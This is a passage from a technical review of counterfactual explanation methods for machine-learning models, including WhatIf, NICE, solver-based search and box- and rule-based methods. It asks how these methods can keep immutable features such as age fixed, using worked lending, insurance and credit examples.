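WhatIf and NICE start from people in the data who already have the desired prediction. WhatIf returns the most similar of them. NICE copies one such person's values to the applicant one feature at a time, which usually leaves more features unchanged than WhatIf does. The published versions of both could change any feature. *From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026), a study of insurance pricing, extended them so that some features stay fixed.

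One version of WhatIf searches for people who match the customer exactly on immutable categories, such as sex, and approximately on immutable numbers, such as age. It then replaces those people's immutable numbers with the customer's own and checks the prediction again. Suppose customer A's lender has four approved customers on file and accepts an age difference of up to two years.

| Past customer | Age | Income | Debt | Score | Score if aged 30 |
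|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 32 | 38 | 9 | 61 | 59 |
| L | 29 | 45 | 12 | 62 | 63 |
| M | 30 | 55 | 20 | 65 | 65 |
| N | 40 | 31 | 10 | 61 | not a match |

Of the three who match, K is the most similar to A but would not have been approved at 30, so the second check removes K. WhatIf returns A's age with L's income of 45 and debt of 12. Following this result, A would borrow 2 more, which makes approval harder. NICE could start from L and copy only the income, since earning 45 is enough with A's present debt. Both methods miss the simpler answer, an income of 40, because nobody on file has that income.

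Sometimes nobody in the data matches the customer. Fernandes Machado and Huang recommend the smallest age tolerance that still leaves someone to copy from. The default allows a difference of 30 per cent, so A could be matched with anyone aged 21 to 39. If there is still no match, the program accepts the people who share the most immutable categories with the customer. The study describes how the program resets numbers, but not whether it resets categories that differ. If it does not, the advice could include a different sex. The researchers report that every explanation in their comparison left the immutable features unchanged.

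A program could instead return nothing, but that would show only that no suitable match is on file. The lender would approve A on an income of 40 even if it had never had such a customer.

Copying a whole person keeps the values consistent, because a real person had all of them. Resetting or copying single features can make them inconsistent. If the program copies 25 years of account history from a 39-year-old and then resets the age to 30, it describes someone who opened an account at age five.

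*ElliCE* offers a similar search among real cases, and removes those that break a constraint before looking for the nearest.

### What happened with insurance customers

Fernandes Machado and Huang compared four methods on 98,058 artificial car-insurance policies that resemble those of a real Canadian programme that tracks how people drive. A model used nine features to predict how often each driver would make a claim. The study treated six as immutable, including age, sex and credit score. The other three were the driver's usual rush-hour pattern (one of four options), whether any extreme acceleration had been recorded, and whether any extreme braking had been recorded.

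The four methods were WhatIf, NICE, DiCE and MOC. MOC is a genetic algorithm that weighs the desired prediction against distance, the number of changes and realism. The table gives averages for 1,000 drivers.

| Method | Explanations that reach the target | Features changed | Explanations per driver | Seconds per driver | Reliable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatIf | 100% | 1.48 | 4.34 | 0.04 | 3.34% |
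| NICE | 100% | 1.22 | 1.42 | 2.46 | 3.78% |
| MOC | 74% | 1.09 | 1.37 | 0.71 | 0.23% |
| DiCE | 100% | 1.60 | 5.15 | 2.32 | 2.98% |

MOC changed the fewest features, but a quarter of its explanations did not reach the target. A filter could remove these, but the researchers warn that it may leave some drivers with no explanation. WhatIf was by far the fastest method.

The comparison is easy because three features with four, two and two options allow only 16 combinations. A program could check all 15 alternatives to a driver's present habits and determine for certain whether any reaches the target. The small number of options probably also explains why DiCE returned about six duplicates per driver. The researchers expect genetic algorithms to be more useful when more features can change.

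The last column shows how severe a filter can be. The researchers wanted the driver's actual claims, not just the model's prediction, to be likely to meet the target. They used conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on data set aside from training to put a range around each new prediction. At the 80 per cent level, the range contains the true outcome for at least 80 per cent of policies on average. They counted an explanation as reliable if the top of its range met the target. They applied this test to the finished explanations from NICE, MOC and DiCE, while WhatIf can apply it to the past customers before choosing among them.

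One driver had a predicted claim frequency of 22 per cent and a target of 20. Avoiding extreme acceleration would lower the prediction to 18 per cent, but the upper end of its range was 35, well above the target. Avoiding extreme braking and all rush-hour driving would lower the prediction to 10 per cent, with an upper end of exactly 20. Across the test drivers, reliable explanations changed an average of 2.69 of the three available features, compared with 1.40 for explanations chosen without the reliability test. The predicted reduction in claims was also larger, at 61 per cent instead of 26. With six features already fixed, the test means that most drivers must either change nearly all the available features or go without reliable advice.

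The guarantee is weaker for any particular explanation than the 80 per cent suggests. It holds on average for customers drawn from the same population as the held-out data, but a search selects points with low predictions. The researchers describe their test as a way to screen out doubtful advice, and do not claim that it certifies any individual recommendation.

They also studied 57,832 real flood-insurance claims from Florida. The model predicted the damage as a share of the insured value from 11 features, three of which could change: whether the building was raised, the type of basement, and where the owner kept the contents. No explanation for the two homeowners in their example met the reliability condition, even at the 80 per cent level, so the researchers replaced the condition with a preference for explanations whose ranges ended lowest.

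For one homeowner without a basement, moving some contents to an upper floor lowered the predicted damage from 46 to 31 per cent. Another counterfactual for the same homeowner involved raising the building and adding a finished basement. This kept every immutable feature fixed, but few owners could do it. Because basement type was declared changeable, the search could switch between any two types, even if the change would mean digging under an existing house.

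The search also held the cause of the damage fixed. Raising a building may make some kinds of damage less likely, and the researchers note that the predicted benefit could then be too high or too low.

### Exact optimisation

An exact method writes the whole problem as equations and logical conditions, including an equation that holds each fixed feature at its original value, and gives it to a solver. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this for models that combine many decision trees.

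Each tree tests conditions such as whether income is above 40. If the trees test income only against the thresholds 35, 40 and 50, these divide the possible incomes into four intervals, and the model treats every income within an interval alike. For each feature, the solver therefore has to choose only an interval or a category. It also chooses one end point in each tree, under constraints that keep the choices consistent. For example, an end point that requires an income above 40 rules out the two lower intervals. Another constraint requires the desired decision to win the combined vote. The solver searches for the solution closest to the person that meets all these constraints.

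To keep age fixed, the analyst constrains it to its current value or interval. An inequality can limit a feature to changing in one direction, and further conditions can link features. The solver cannot return a point that breaks any of these conditions. It does not have to try every combination, because it can discard a whole group once it has shown that nothing in the group could work or beat the best answer so far. Given enough time, it either finds the nearest permitted point or proves that there is none.

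A solver can also handle the formula of the lender's model, even though that model is not a tree. If A's age is fixed at 30 and A can earn at most 5 more and repay at most 3, the solver would report that no solution exists. The search with a penalty instead made A two years older.

Khouna and colleagues ran 250 searches on each of ten datasets, with each search limited to 15 minutes. Their standard models combined 100 trees, each at most five questions deep. The next table shows median times, including problem setup, for one common type, a random forest that adds up the trees' confidence scores. Constraint programming, their own approach, works directly with the intervals and logical conditions. Integer programming translates everything into linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

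| Dataset | Features | Constraint programming | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5 | 2.0 s | 12.0 s |
| German credit | 9 | 3.4 s | 13.9 s |
| Adult (US census) | 11 | 4.6 s | 10.3 s |
| Online news | 47 | 6.3 s | 41.9 s |
| Spambase (emails) | 57 | 11.6 s | 61.9 s |

Both approaches found a provably nearest point within the limit in more than 99 per cent of searches. When the researchers also required the result to resemble real data, constraint programming took 9 to 43 seconds on the ten datasets. No approach was best in every setting, and a method based on yes-or-no logic was usually faster when each tree cast a single vote instead of giving a confidence score. Karimi and colleagues' earlier exact method was much slower than the leading approaches in every setting.

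These searches fixed no features, so the times are only a rough guide for an applicant with constraints. Fixing a feature leaves the solver fewer combinations, which should often make the search faster. But proving that no answer exists can take longer than finding one, and a solver that runs out of time before finding an answer hasn't proved that none exists.

The extra seconds an exact method takes can matter to applicants, because quicker, approximate methods sometimes produced changes more than ten times as large as necessary in earlier comparisons cited by Khouna and colleagues. However, exact methods need access to the model's internal structure, which a company that rents its model may not have. Their guarantees also cover only the conditions someone has specified. If nobody specifies that account history cannot grow faster than age, the solver may return the impossible customer from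 the earlier section, since that result can be optimal under the conditions it was given.

### The six approaches compared

The table assumes that the software applies each approach correctly and that somebody has listed the right fixed features.

| Approach | Can the output break the constraint? | Can it miss an answer? | Can it prove that none exists? | Does it handle linked features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
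| Mask or projection | No | Yes, unless the problem is simple, as with a linear model | Not in general | Only if the projection includes the link |
| Penalty | Yes | Yes | No | It discourages violations but allows them |
| Sampling permitted features | No | Yes | Only by trying every combination | Only if the program changes linked features together |
| Filtering afterwards | No | Yes, and more often as the number of fixed features grows | No | Yes, any rule that it can check |
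| Copying from real people | Not with a full match, but possibly with a partial one | Yes, if no suitable person is in the data | No | Partly, since resetting or copying single values can break a link |
| Exact optimisation | No | No, given enough time | Yes, given enough time | Yes, if somebody writes the link as a condition |

Comparing the fixed features before and after any search takes almost no time and would catch forbidden changes that a penalty let through or a bad partial match. Blindspots are harder to repair because the search returns no answer to check. A lender could combine methods by using a fast one first and an exact solver only for applicants left without advice, since it matters most for them whether the search failed or no allowed change would lead to approval.

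## Why do few box and rule methods accept such constraints?

Most of the search methods described so far return single points, and a programmer can usually hold a feature fixed in them easily. Methods that return boxes or rules have rarely offered that option. Dandl and colleagues reviewed seven approaches that search for boxes and found that none let a user require some features to stay at the person's current values. They call this requirement a sparsity constraint because the box then varies fewer features.

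Dandl and colleagues wanted a single box around a given person in which the prediction stays the same, so they also checked whether each method's result has to contain the person and whether it is a single box.

| Method | Original purpose | Must the result contain the person? | One box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set methods | Find all inputs whose output falls in a given range | No | No |
| Column generation | Build a classifier out of boxes | No | No |
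| MaxBox | Find the largest box of data points with one outcome | No | Yes |
| PRIM | Find a region where the average outcome is high | No | Yes |
| Anchors | Explain one prediction | Yes | Yes |
| MAIRE | Explain one prediction | Yes | Yes |
| LORE | Explain one prediction and how to reverse it | Yes | Yes |

### Boxes that describe data

The first four methods do their calculations without reference to any particular person. Level-set methods use many boxes to approximate a level set, which is the set of all inputs for which a model's output falls in a chosen range, such as all customers whose score is at least 60. Column generation is an optimisation technique that adds promising candidates step by step instead of listing them all at the start. Dash, Günlük and Wei used it in 2018 to build a set of boxes that together classify a whole population accurately.

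MaxBox, which Eckstein and colleagues published in 2002, takes data points labelled positive or negative and looks for the box with the most positive points and no negative ones. It starts with a box around all the data and picks a negative point inside it. Suppose this point is a refused customer aged 25 who earns 45 and owes 15. MaxBox can exclude this customer by keeping only higher or only lower ages, incomes or debts, which gives six smaller boxes. It then repeats this with each smaller box and discards any that cannot beat the best one found so far.

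PRIM, the patient rule induction method of Friedman and Fisher (1999), removes one thin slice of a box of customers at a time, such as the youngest 5 per cent or the 5 per cent with the highest debts. It always chooses the slice whose removal most raises the average outcome of the customers who remain, and stops when few enough are left. It then enlarges the box again where this raises the average.

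Neither method involves an applicant whose age could stay fixed, but Dandl and colleagues adapted both, along with MAIRE, to include one.

### Boxes and rules for one person

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, searches for a short list of the person's own values that keeps the prediction the same in most cases, by default 95 per cent. Suppose debts among the lender's customers are whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 50. For someone with A's age and income, a debt of 0 leads to approval and the other 50 possible debts lead to refusal. Anchors could therefore explain A's refusal by an age of 30 and an income of 30, a rule that is right 98 per cent of the time. This rule describes the model's decisions well, but it leaves out the one change in debt that would get A the loan.

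An anchor holds some features at their current values, but the search selects which ones, and the user cannot require age to be one of them.

Sharma, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *MAIRE*, give each feature j a lower limit l_j and an upper limit u_j, and solve

maximise coverage(l, u) subject to precision(l, u) ≥ P.

Coverage is the share of data points inside the box, and precision is the share of those points that get the same prediction as the person. Both jump whenever a limit passes a data point, so MAIRE replaces them with smooth approximations and uses their gradients to improve the limits. A penalty moves the box back if it no longer contains the person. One rule from the German credit data covers homeowners aged over 38 and up to 54 with loans of between 20 and 25 months. The model rates 94 per cent of them as good customers.

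MAIRE's users can limit the number of features in a rule, but the program meets this limit by dropping conditions, which lets those features vary instead of holding them fixed.

LORE, the method from *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, creates imaginary people similar to the applicant, runs the model on each, and trains a small decision tree on the resulting decisions. The applicant's path through the tree becomes a rule for the present decision. Paths that end in the other decision become counterfactual rules, and LORE returns those that require the fewest changes. The 2018 version did not let users exclude rules that change their age.

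### Description rather than advice

Few of these methods accept such constraints, most likely because most were never meant to advise anyone. Dandl and colleagues point out that the data-mining methods do not require the person to be in the box, and *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which presents a newer rule-based method, notes that Anchors provides no counterfactual explanations. It is an inference that developers left out fixed features for this reason, but the way they measure success supports it.

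A method that describes a model usually looks for the largest possible box, and fixing a feature makes the box smaller. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) measures the size of a box by its volume, the product of its widths. The earlier box of refusals around A has widths of 12 in age, 39 in income and 40 in debt, so its volume is 18,720. If age has to stay at 30, the box's width in age is 0, and so is its volume. Every box with a fixed feature would have zero volume, so comparing volumes would not separate good boxes from bad ones.

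MAIRE has a related difficulty. Its approximation counts a point as inside the box only if each value is strictly above the lower limit. If both limits for age were 30, the box would exclude even A. The developer can easily solve both problems by measuring the box in the free features only, but has to plan for it.

### What a missing condition means

A second possible cause is the ambiguity described earlier. A feature missing from a rule can take any value, while a feature missing from advice keeps its current value.

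This explanation is also an inference, since none of these papers gives it as a reason for the missing option. It can explain why a limit on the length of a rule seemed sufficient, but not the whole gap, because some researchers have settled the ambiguity and still do not let users choose the fixed features. Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies*, define a local rule as a set of ranges for some features while all the others keep the person's values. In their example, a 20-year-old man who earns 35,000 and works 25 hours a week has been refused a loan. The rule changes his hours to between 35 and 50 and his salary to between 40,000 and 50,000, and leaves everything else, including his age and sex, unchanged. Their regional rules apply to a group of similar people and keep the other features within intervals instead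 of at single values.

### Too few similar people

A third difficulty, which Dandl and colleagues note, is that fixing features leaves fewer data points near the person. This matters for methods that learn their boxes from data. In most of the experiments by Bewley and colleagues, for example, every candidate region had to contain at least 2 per cent of the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, only about 17 were exactly 30 years old, so no region confined to that age could meet that minimum.

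The shortage is real, but a program that can query the model can avoid it by generating as many imaginary 30-year-olds as it needs, as Dandl and colleagues also suggest. A counterfactual rule also doesn't need to be confined to one age. A already meets the age condition of a rule for people aged 25 to 40. The remaining risk is that a rule that is right for 90 per cent of that range may be wrong at 30.

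### All or nothing

The limited choices in Anchors seem to be another obstacle, since its box can contain only the person's present value or the full range for each feature. Dandl and colleagues conclude from this limit that they cannot adapt Anchors to their purpose. Their reason is sound for finding good boundaries. In the example with A's age, income and debt, releasing any one feature completely would let in an approved customer, so a box that must contain only refusals shrinks to A's own point. Anchors cannot represent the best box for A, which is much larger.

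Fixing a feature, however, requires only the first of the two choices, which is to allow just its present value. A version of Anchors could start with age already on the list and search for the rest, so the restricted choice does not prevent users from fixing age.

The usual remedy for the small boxes is to divide numerical features into bins beforehand, so that an anchor on age means "26 to 35" instead of exactly 30. The boxes become larger, but age is then fixed only to within a ten-year range.

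### Is the search too hard?

Finding the largest box is hard. Dandl and colleagues cite a proof by Eckstein and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard when the features that define the box are not given in advance. Havasi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, even approximating the largest box takes a number of model queries of the order of

D! / ((D/2)!)²

for an even number D of features. This is 184,756 for 20 features and 252 for ten.

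These results support letting users fix features. If an applicant fixes ten of the 20, only ten are left to vary, and the worst-case figure falls to 252. Dandl and colleagues recommend fixed features partly because they reduce the search. So although computational difficulty explains why the methods take shortcuts, it doesn't explain why they don't let users fix features.

Some rule methods already fix features as an internal step. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) tests a proposed rule by turning its conditions into constraints on a counterfactual search, much like the earlier test for a sufficient reason. The algorithm supplies these constraints and changes them for each rule, but the same search could accept constraints from the applicant.

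The method of Havasi and colleagues comes even closer. It looks for a box in which a simple model matches the complex model it explains. It first finds a range for each feature separately, holding the others at the person's values. It then merges these ranges into boxes that vary two features, then more, until every feature varies, so each intermediate box keeps some features fixed. A user who wanted age fixed could merge only the other features' ranges, though the paper describes no such option.

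### A rule method with a filter

The 2023 verdict has at least one exception, the 2022 version of LORE, although LORE does not produce the kind of box that Dandl and colleagues wanted. It accepts a list of constraints from the user, each of which can require a feature to keep its current value, or prevent it from rising or falling. The program collects all the paths in its tree that lead to the other decision, removes those that break a constraint, and returns the remaining ones with the fewest changes.

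Dandl and colleagues include this version in their row for LORE. Their conclusion still holds for boxes around the person, because LORE applies the user's list to its counterfactual rules but not to the rule for the present decision.

Like any filter, this one can remove every option it is given even when an acceptable one exists elsewhere, because LORE grows the tree before it applies the constraints. Suppose the tree for A has two paths to approval. One requires an age of at least 41, and the other requires an age below 41, an income of at least 41 and a debt of at most 11. If A's age is fixed, the filter should remove the first path and keep the second. But another tree might have only paths like the first, and the filter would then leave nothing, although a higher income would get A approved.

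As its developers define it, the test is also stricter than necessary for numbers, because a rule's conditions must imply the user's constraint. "Sex is male" implies that a man's sex has not changed, but "age below 41" does not imply an age of exactly 30. Read literally, the test would reject the second path too. Checking whether A's present age meets the rule's condition would avoid this.

### Rules that leave the constraints for later

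Amoukou and Brunel make no assumptions about which changes are possible, and suggest that users who have such information apply it to the finished rules. This is riskier than it sounds, because their method first chooses which features to change. For a set S of features, it estimates the probability of the desired decision if the features in S take new values typical of the data while the others stay as they are:

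P(f(X) is the desired decision | the features outside S keep the person's values).

It then selects the smallest set of features for which this probability reaches a threshold, 90 per cent in their experiments, and looks for suitable ranges. If that set contains age, a filter applied afterwards discards the rule, even if a slightly larger set without age would have worked. The search covers combinations of the ten features that its model uses most, so it would be better to remove age from those ten at the start.

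The threshold can also hide options. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a random new income gets A approved about 60 per cent of the time, and a random new debt almost never does. Neither feature reaches the 90 per cent threshold, although an income of 40 or a debt of 0 would get A approved. The probability measures how common such values are, but an applicant only needs to know whether one is within reach.

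Bewley and colleagues openly acknowledge the gap in their method. They write that it lacks a facility for actionability constraints and can tell people to lower their age. It ranks rules by

cost = number of features to change − share of the data inside the rule's region.

The share is at most 1, so fewer changes take priority, and a change of age counts the same as any other. In their diabetes example, they explained the predictions for 23 people whom a model had classed as diabetic. Twelve received the rule "glucose at most 139.5 and age at most 30.5". Seven of the twelve were over 30, and six of those already had low enough glucose, so they could meet the rule only by becoming younger.

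The researchers believe that they could add constraints without major changes. The method's structure supports this, at least for features that nobody can change. The program uses the limits in its rules to divide all possible people into cells. Everyone in a cell is on the same side of each limit, so a given rule requires all of them to change the same features. For each cell, the program could discard the rules that change age and choose the best of the rest. Constraints that differ from person to person are harder to add, because two people in the same cell may need different rules if one can earn 10 more and the other only 5.

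*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) builds its rules from single-feature substitutions. Filtering out rules that change an immutable feature would be comparatively safe here, because no rule would combine a forbidden change with a useful one. But single-feature rules would not be enough for an applicant who has to change both income and debt.

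### Rules for whole groups

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) presents AReS, which summarises the available changes for many people at once. It is meant mainly for decision makers who want to check a model before they use it. Each rule consists of a group description, a present condition and a new condition. For the invented lender, one rule could be as follows.

| Part | Condition |
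|---|---|
| Group | Age under 35 |
| If | Income below 52 and debt at most 10 |
| Then | Income at least 52 and debt at most 10 |

The second and third parts must mention the same features, and everything else about the person stays the same. Age appears here only in the description of the group, so nobody has to change it to follow the rule.

Users can influence the changes in two ways. One is to give each feature a cost. Since experts find it hard to put a number on how difficult a change is, AReS can learn the costs from comparisons of two features at a time. If β_i and β_j are the costs of features i and j, the share of experts who consider i harder to change should be

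e^β_i / (e^β_i + e^β_j).

If 80 per cent of experts think that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the cost of changing income is higher by about 1.4. These costs are only one term in an objective that also rewards correct rules and rules that cover many people, so a high cost for age discourages changes to age without forbidding them. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated the experts with random numbers, so the results do not show how well realistic costs would protect immutable features.

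The other, stricter way is to limit the candidate conditions from which AReS builds its rules. Users can supply their own lists of these conditions. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which tests and improves AReS, describes how users can set the list for the groups, for example to compare men and women. The changes have a separate list, and if a user removed every condition on age from it, no rule could change age. Rawal and Lakkaraju do not present the list as a tool for this, but it follows from how the rules are built. The ban would apply to everyone the summary covers, so it suits age better than a limit on working hours that differs from person to person.

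### When the user chooses the features

*Viewing the process of generating counterfactuals as a source of knowledge* (Lemaire, Guyomard and colleagues, 2023) uses a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that makes it easy to choose which features to change. The model treats features as independent within each class. The method divides each feature into intervals and stores, for every person, how far a move to each other interval would shift the prediction. The effects of several moves add up, so the program can find a counterfactual with few changes by taking the most helpful move, then the next most helpful, until the decision changes. Users can select the features they want to act on, or allow moves only to a neighbouring interval.

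For data on 7,043 customers of a fictitious telephone company, the table needed only 26 entries per person. The researchers grouped customers by the changes that would most affect the model's prediction of whether they would leave. They left out how long customers had been under contract, whether they were senior citizens, and whether they had dependants, because the company could not change these. The approach depends on effects that add up, which most complex models do not have.

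The table below compares the options the researchers describe. Its statements about what a method could do are inferences from how the method works, except those about metarules, which are the researchers' own expectations.

| Method | Output | Can a user fix a feature? | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set methods, column generation | Many boxes, not tied to a person | No | |
| MaxBox and PRIM, original versions | One box, not tied to a person | No | |
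| Anchors | Present values that keep the decision the same | No | The search chooses the fixed features, but could start from a user's list |
| MAIRE, original version | Box around the person with the same decision | No | Users can only limit the number of conditions |
| LORE, 2018 | Rule for the decision, and counterfactual rules | No | |
| LORE, 2022 | The same | Yes, in the counterfactual rules | A filter removes rules that break the user's constraints |
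| AReS | Counterfactual rules for groups | Indirectly | Costs discourage changes, and a restricted list of conditions could forbid them |
| Local and regional counterfactual rules | Ranges for a small set of features | Not during the search | Users can filter the finished rules |
| Counterfactual metarules | Counterfactual rules for groups and individuals | No | The program could discard forbidden rules in each cell |
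| Guarantee regions | Box where a simple model matches a complex one | No | The program could merge only the free features |
| Naive Bayes table | New intervals for the changed features | Yes | The user selects the features that may change |

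## How does a box method work when features can be fixed?

Dandl and colleagues reviewed seven box methods, found that none let users fix features, and then adapted three of them, MaxBox, PRIM and MAIRE, to allow it. The adapted methods produce boxes around a person, called interpretable regional descriptors, in which the prediction stays the same. For a refused applicant, such a box shows which changes would not alter the decision. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a person will develop diabetes. If every realistic amount of sport lies inside the person's box, doing more sport will not change the prediction. Eating meat only one day a week lies outside the box, so it might change the prediction.

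### The largest box around one person

The user first decides which predictions count as the same. For the invented lender, these are refusals. For a model that returns a number, they are predictions within a range, such as a 30 to 60 per cent chance of default for "moderate risk". Dandl and colleagues then judge a box B as MAIRE does, by its coverage (the share of all points that lie in it) and its precision (the share of its points that get the same prediction as the person). They add locality, which is 1 if the person lies in B and 0 otherwise.

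The task is to find the box that solves

maximise coverage(B) subject to precision(B) = 1 and locality(B) = 1.

Suppose the lender's customers are spread evenly over the possible ages, incomes and debts. A box's coverage is then its share of the total volume. The largest box of refusals around A spans ages from 18 to just under 40, incomes from 0 to 30 and debts from 10 to 50. It contains 9.3 per cent of all possible customers. The earlier box around A, with ages up to 30 and incomes up to 39, contains 6.6 per cent.

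The difference comes from how the two boxes use A's missing ten points. A box can safely include everyone who is younger than A, earns less and owes more. It can also extend to older ages, higher incomes and lower debts, as long as these extensions add up to less than ten points. Ten points enlarge the box most when they extend its narrowest side. Ages from 18 to 30 span only 12 years, so adding ten years nearly doubles the box, while adding ten units to the income range would enlarge it by a third and adding ten to the debt range by a quarter.

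Dandl and colleagues call a box maximal if moving any side outwards would include a point with a different prediction. The largest box is always maximal, but a maximal box can be much smaller. If all values are whole numbers, the earlier box around A is maximal, because allowing one more year, one more unit of income or one less unit of debt would include someone with a score of 60.

They also prove two results that help a user interpret the widths. In a maximal box, a feature that the model does not use covers its whole range. In a box with a precision of 1, a feature that could change the person's prediction on its own never covers its whole range. A user can therefore learn something about a feature's influence from its interval, but only if the feature was free to vary, because a fixed feature has a single value in the box whether or not the model uses it.

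### Why the constraint has to come first

The table shows why finding the largest box and then cutting it at the person's age gives a worse answer for A.

| Box of refusals around A | Age | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 18 to under 40 | 0 to 30 | 10 to 50 |
| The same box, cut at age 30 afterwards | 30 | 0 to 30 | 10 to 50 |
| Age fixed before the search | 30 | 0 to under 40 | 10 to 50 |
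| Age and income fixed before the search | 30 | 30 | over 0 to 50 |

The first search uses all ten points on age. Cutting the box afterwards wastes those points and leaves a box that stops at A's present income, so A might conclude that earning 31 is worth trying. If age is fixed from the start, the search uses the points on income instead, and the box shows that no income below 40 will help as long as A owes at least 10. This box covers 32 per cent of the possible combinations of income and debt, compared with 24 per cent for the cut box.

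Cutting a valid box always leaves a valid box, so a search with age fixed gives a box at least as good as the cut one, though sometimes no better. For example, if A's income is fixed at 30 and age is free, the largest box covers ages from 18 to under 40 and debts from 10 to 50, as in the first row, because the ten points had already gone to age.

The German credit example of Dandl and colleagues shows how large the effect can be in a model with nine features. The customer is the 22-year-old woman from the first section who wants €4,000 for a car. In the third column of the table, all nine features can vary together, and in the fourth, one can vary while the other eight stay fixed.

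| Feature | Customer | All features free | Only this feature free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19 to 22 | 19 to 75 |
| Housing | rented | rented | rented, owned or free |
| Job | skilled | skilled or highly skilled | unskilled, skilled or highly skilled |
| Loan amount | €4,000 | €4,000 to €5,389 | €2,127 to €8,424 |
| Loan duration | 30 months | 26 to 33 months | 6 to 44 months |

If nothing else changed, the customer would remain a moderate risk at every age in the data, though she might think from the third column that her rating could change on her 23rd birthday. The range for age is narrow because the other features are allowed to vary too, and it may also be partly because the search does not guarantee the largest box.

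The two columns are extremes. A real applicant would more likely want to fix two or three features, such as age and sex, and see how far the rest could vary together, but the example does not include such a box.

### From the constraint to a finished box

The method of Dandl and colleagues first restricts the search. The program varies one feature at a time, keeps the others at the person's values, and notes where the prediction first changes. For A, this gives ages from 18 to 40, incomes from 0 to 40 and debts from 0 to 50, with approval at age 40, income 40 or debt 0. Together these ranges form what the researchers call the largest local box. For a categorical feature, the program keeps every category that leaves the prediction unchanged. If the user declares a feature immutable, its range shrinks to the person's present value.

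The local box is usually too large. About 3 per cent of the customers in A's local box, such as a 39-year-old who earns 39 and owes 5, would get approval. But the restriction loses no solution, because every box that solves the original problem lies inside the local box.

To see why, suppose a box around A contained only refusals but reached an income of 45. A box allows every combination of its values, so it would also contain someone with A's age and debt and an income of 40. The lender would approve that person, so the box could not contain only refusals. Dandl and colleagues prove the theorem without fixed features, but the same argument works for all boxes that keep A's age at 30. The program tests only values on an evenly spaced grid, so it may detect a change of decision late and make the local box a little too large. This takes extra time but excludes no solution.

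The program then measures coverage and precision on a set of points. These can be the model's training points inside the local box or new points generated evenly within it. If age is fixed, every point in the set has A's age. Coverage is measured as a share of these points because a volume would be zero once age was fixed.

MaxBox and PRIM search by starting with the local box and shrinking it until every point in it has the same prediction as the person, while MAIRE starts with the person's point and expands it into a box.

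MaxBox picks a point with the wrong prediction and tries each way of cutting it out of the box. Suppose A's age is fixed and the point is a 30-year-old who earns 36 and owes 3, whom the lender would approve. The program could keep only incomes below 36, incomes above 36, debts above 3 or debts below 3. Keeping only incomes above 36 or debts below 3 would exclude A, so the adapted version discards those two options and continues with the others. If age were free and the point were a 35-year-old, the program would also have to try keeping only customers under 35. The number of combinations grows quickly over many cuts, so each fixed feature can save a lot of work.

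The adapted PRIM repeatedly removes the thin slice whose removal leaves the highest precision, skipping any slice that contains the person. Once the box contains only the right prediction, it adds back the largest slices that keep this true. It breaks any remaining ties at random, so two runs for the same person can return different boxes.

The adapted MAIRE still adjusts the limits by following gradients, but requires a precision of 1 instead of 0.95. After the box first includes a wrong prediction, the search runs for at most 100 more steps. The search then returns the largest box it found that contained only the right prediction.

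All three methods use the model's predictions only at the points they were given, so a final step checks the box with new points. It removes slices in which it finds a wrong prediction, then tries to add slices on every side. New slices are at first a tenth as wide as the feature's full range. The program runs the model on 100 random points in each new slice and adds the slice if all the predictions are right. When it can add nothing more, it tries thinner slices.

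This widening step could undo the user's constraint, because the published pseudocode tries to widen every feature and takes no list of fixed ones. Everyone in A's box would still be refused if they were up to 5.7 years younger, which is a tenth of the lender's age range. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would therefore add these younger ages to a box where age should stay at 30. The pseudocode for MAIRE also has no step that keeps a fixed feature's limits in place. A programmer can prevent both problems by skipping the fixed features.

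A precision of 1 is also only an estimate. If the lender would approve 1 per cent of the people in a slice, the chance that 100 random points miss all of them is about 37 per cent. Havasi and colleagues use a stricter test, in which M random points from the box must all pass, where

M = log δ / log ρ, rounded up.

ρ is the share of the box that must be right, and 1 − δ is the required confidence. To be 99 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of a box is right, the program needs 459 points. The algorithm makes the test stricter with each repetition, because repeated attempts give a bad box more chances to pass.

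A box can easily fix the value of one feature, but it can't easily represent a link between features, because each feature has its own interval. A box that covers ages from 18 to 40 and account histories from 0 to 20 years includes an 18-year-old with a 20-year-old account. Dandl and colleagues leave such links to later research. Links can also matter for other kinds of explanation. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show that ignoring them can greatly increase the number of redundant sufficient reasons. They use the set of cases each reason covers to discard the redundant ones. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) builds more general constraints into a box search, but it looks for the largest box of people whose decision no permitted change can alter.

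### What the benchmark measured

Dandl and colleagues compared their three adapted methods with Anchors on six datasets with between 7 and 18 features, on subjects ranging from diabetes to tic-tac-toe. For each dataset, they trained four kinds of model: a single box, a linear or logistic model, a small neural network and a random forest. They then searched for boxes around five held-out cases per dataset, for 120 combinations of case and model in total. They set Anchors to a precision of 1 and divided its numerical features into 20 bins.

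The next table shows the results when the methods used the training data. The researchers judged whether a box was maximal by testing it on 1,000 new points from the local box.

| Method | Model calls | Maximal boxes | Model calls with final step | Maximal boxes with final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | 184 | 6% | 55,769 | 41% |
| PRIM | 184 | 18% | 46,070 | 39% |
| MAIRE | 184 | 4% | 68,126 | 41% |
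| Anchors | 26,402 | 16% | 94,448 | 40% |

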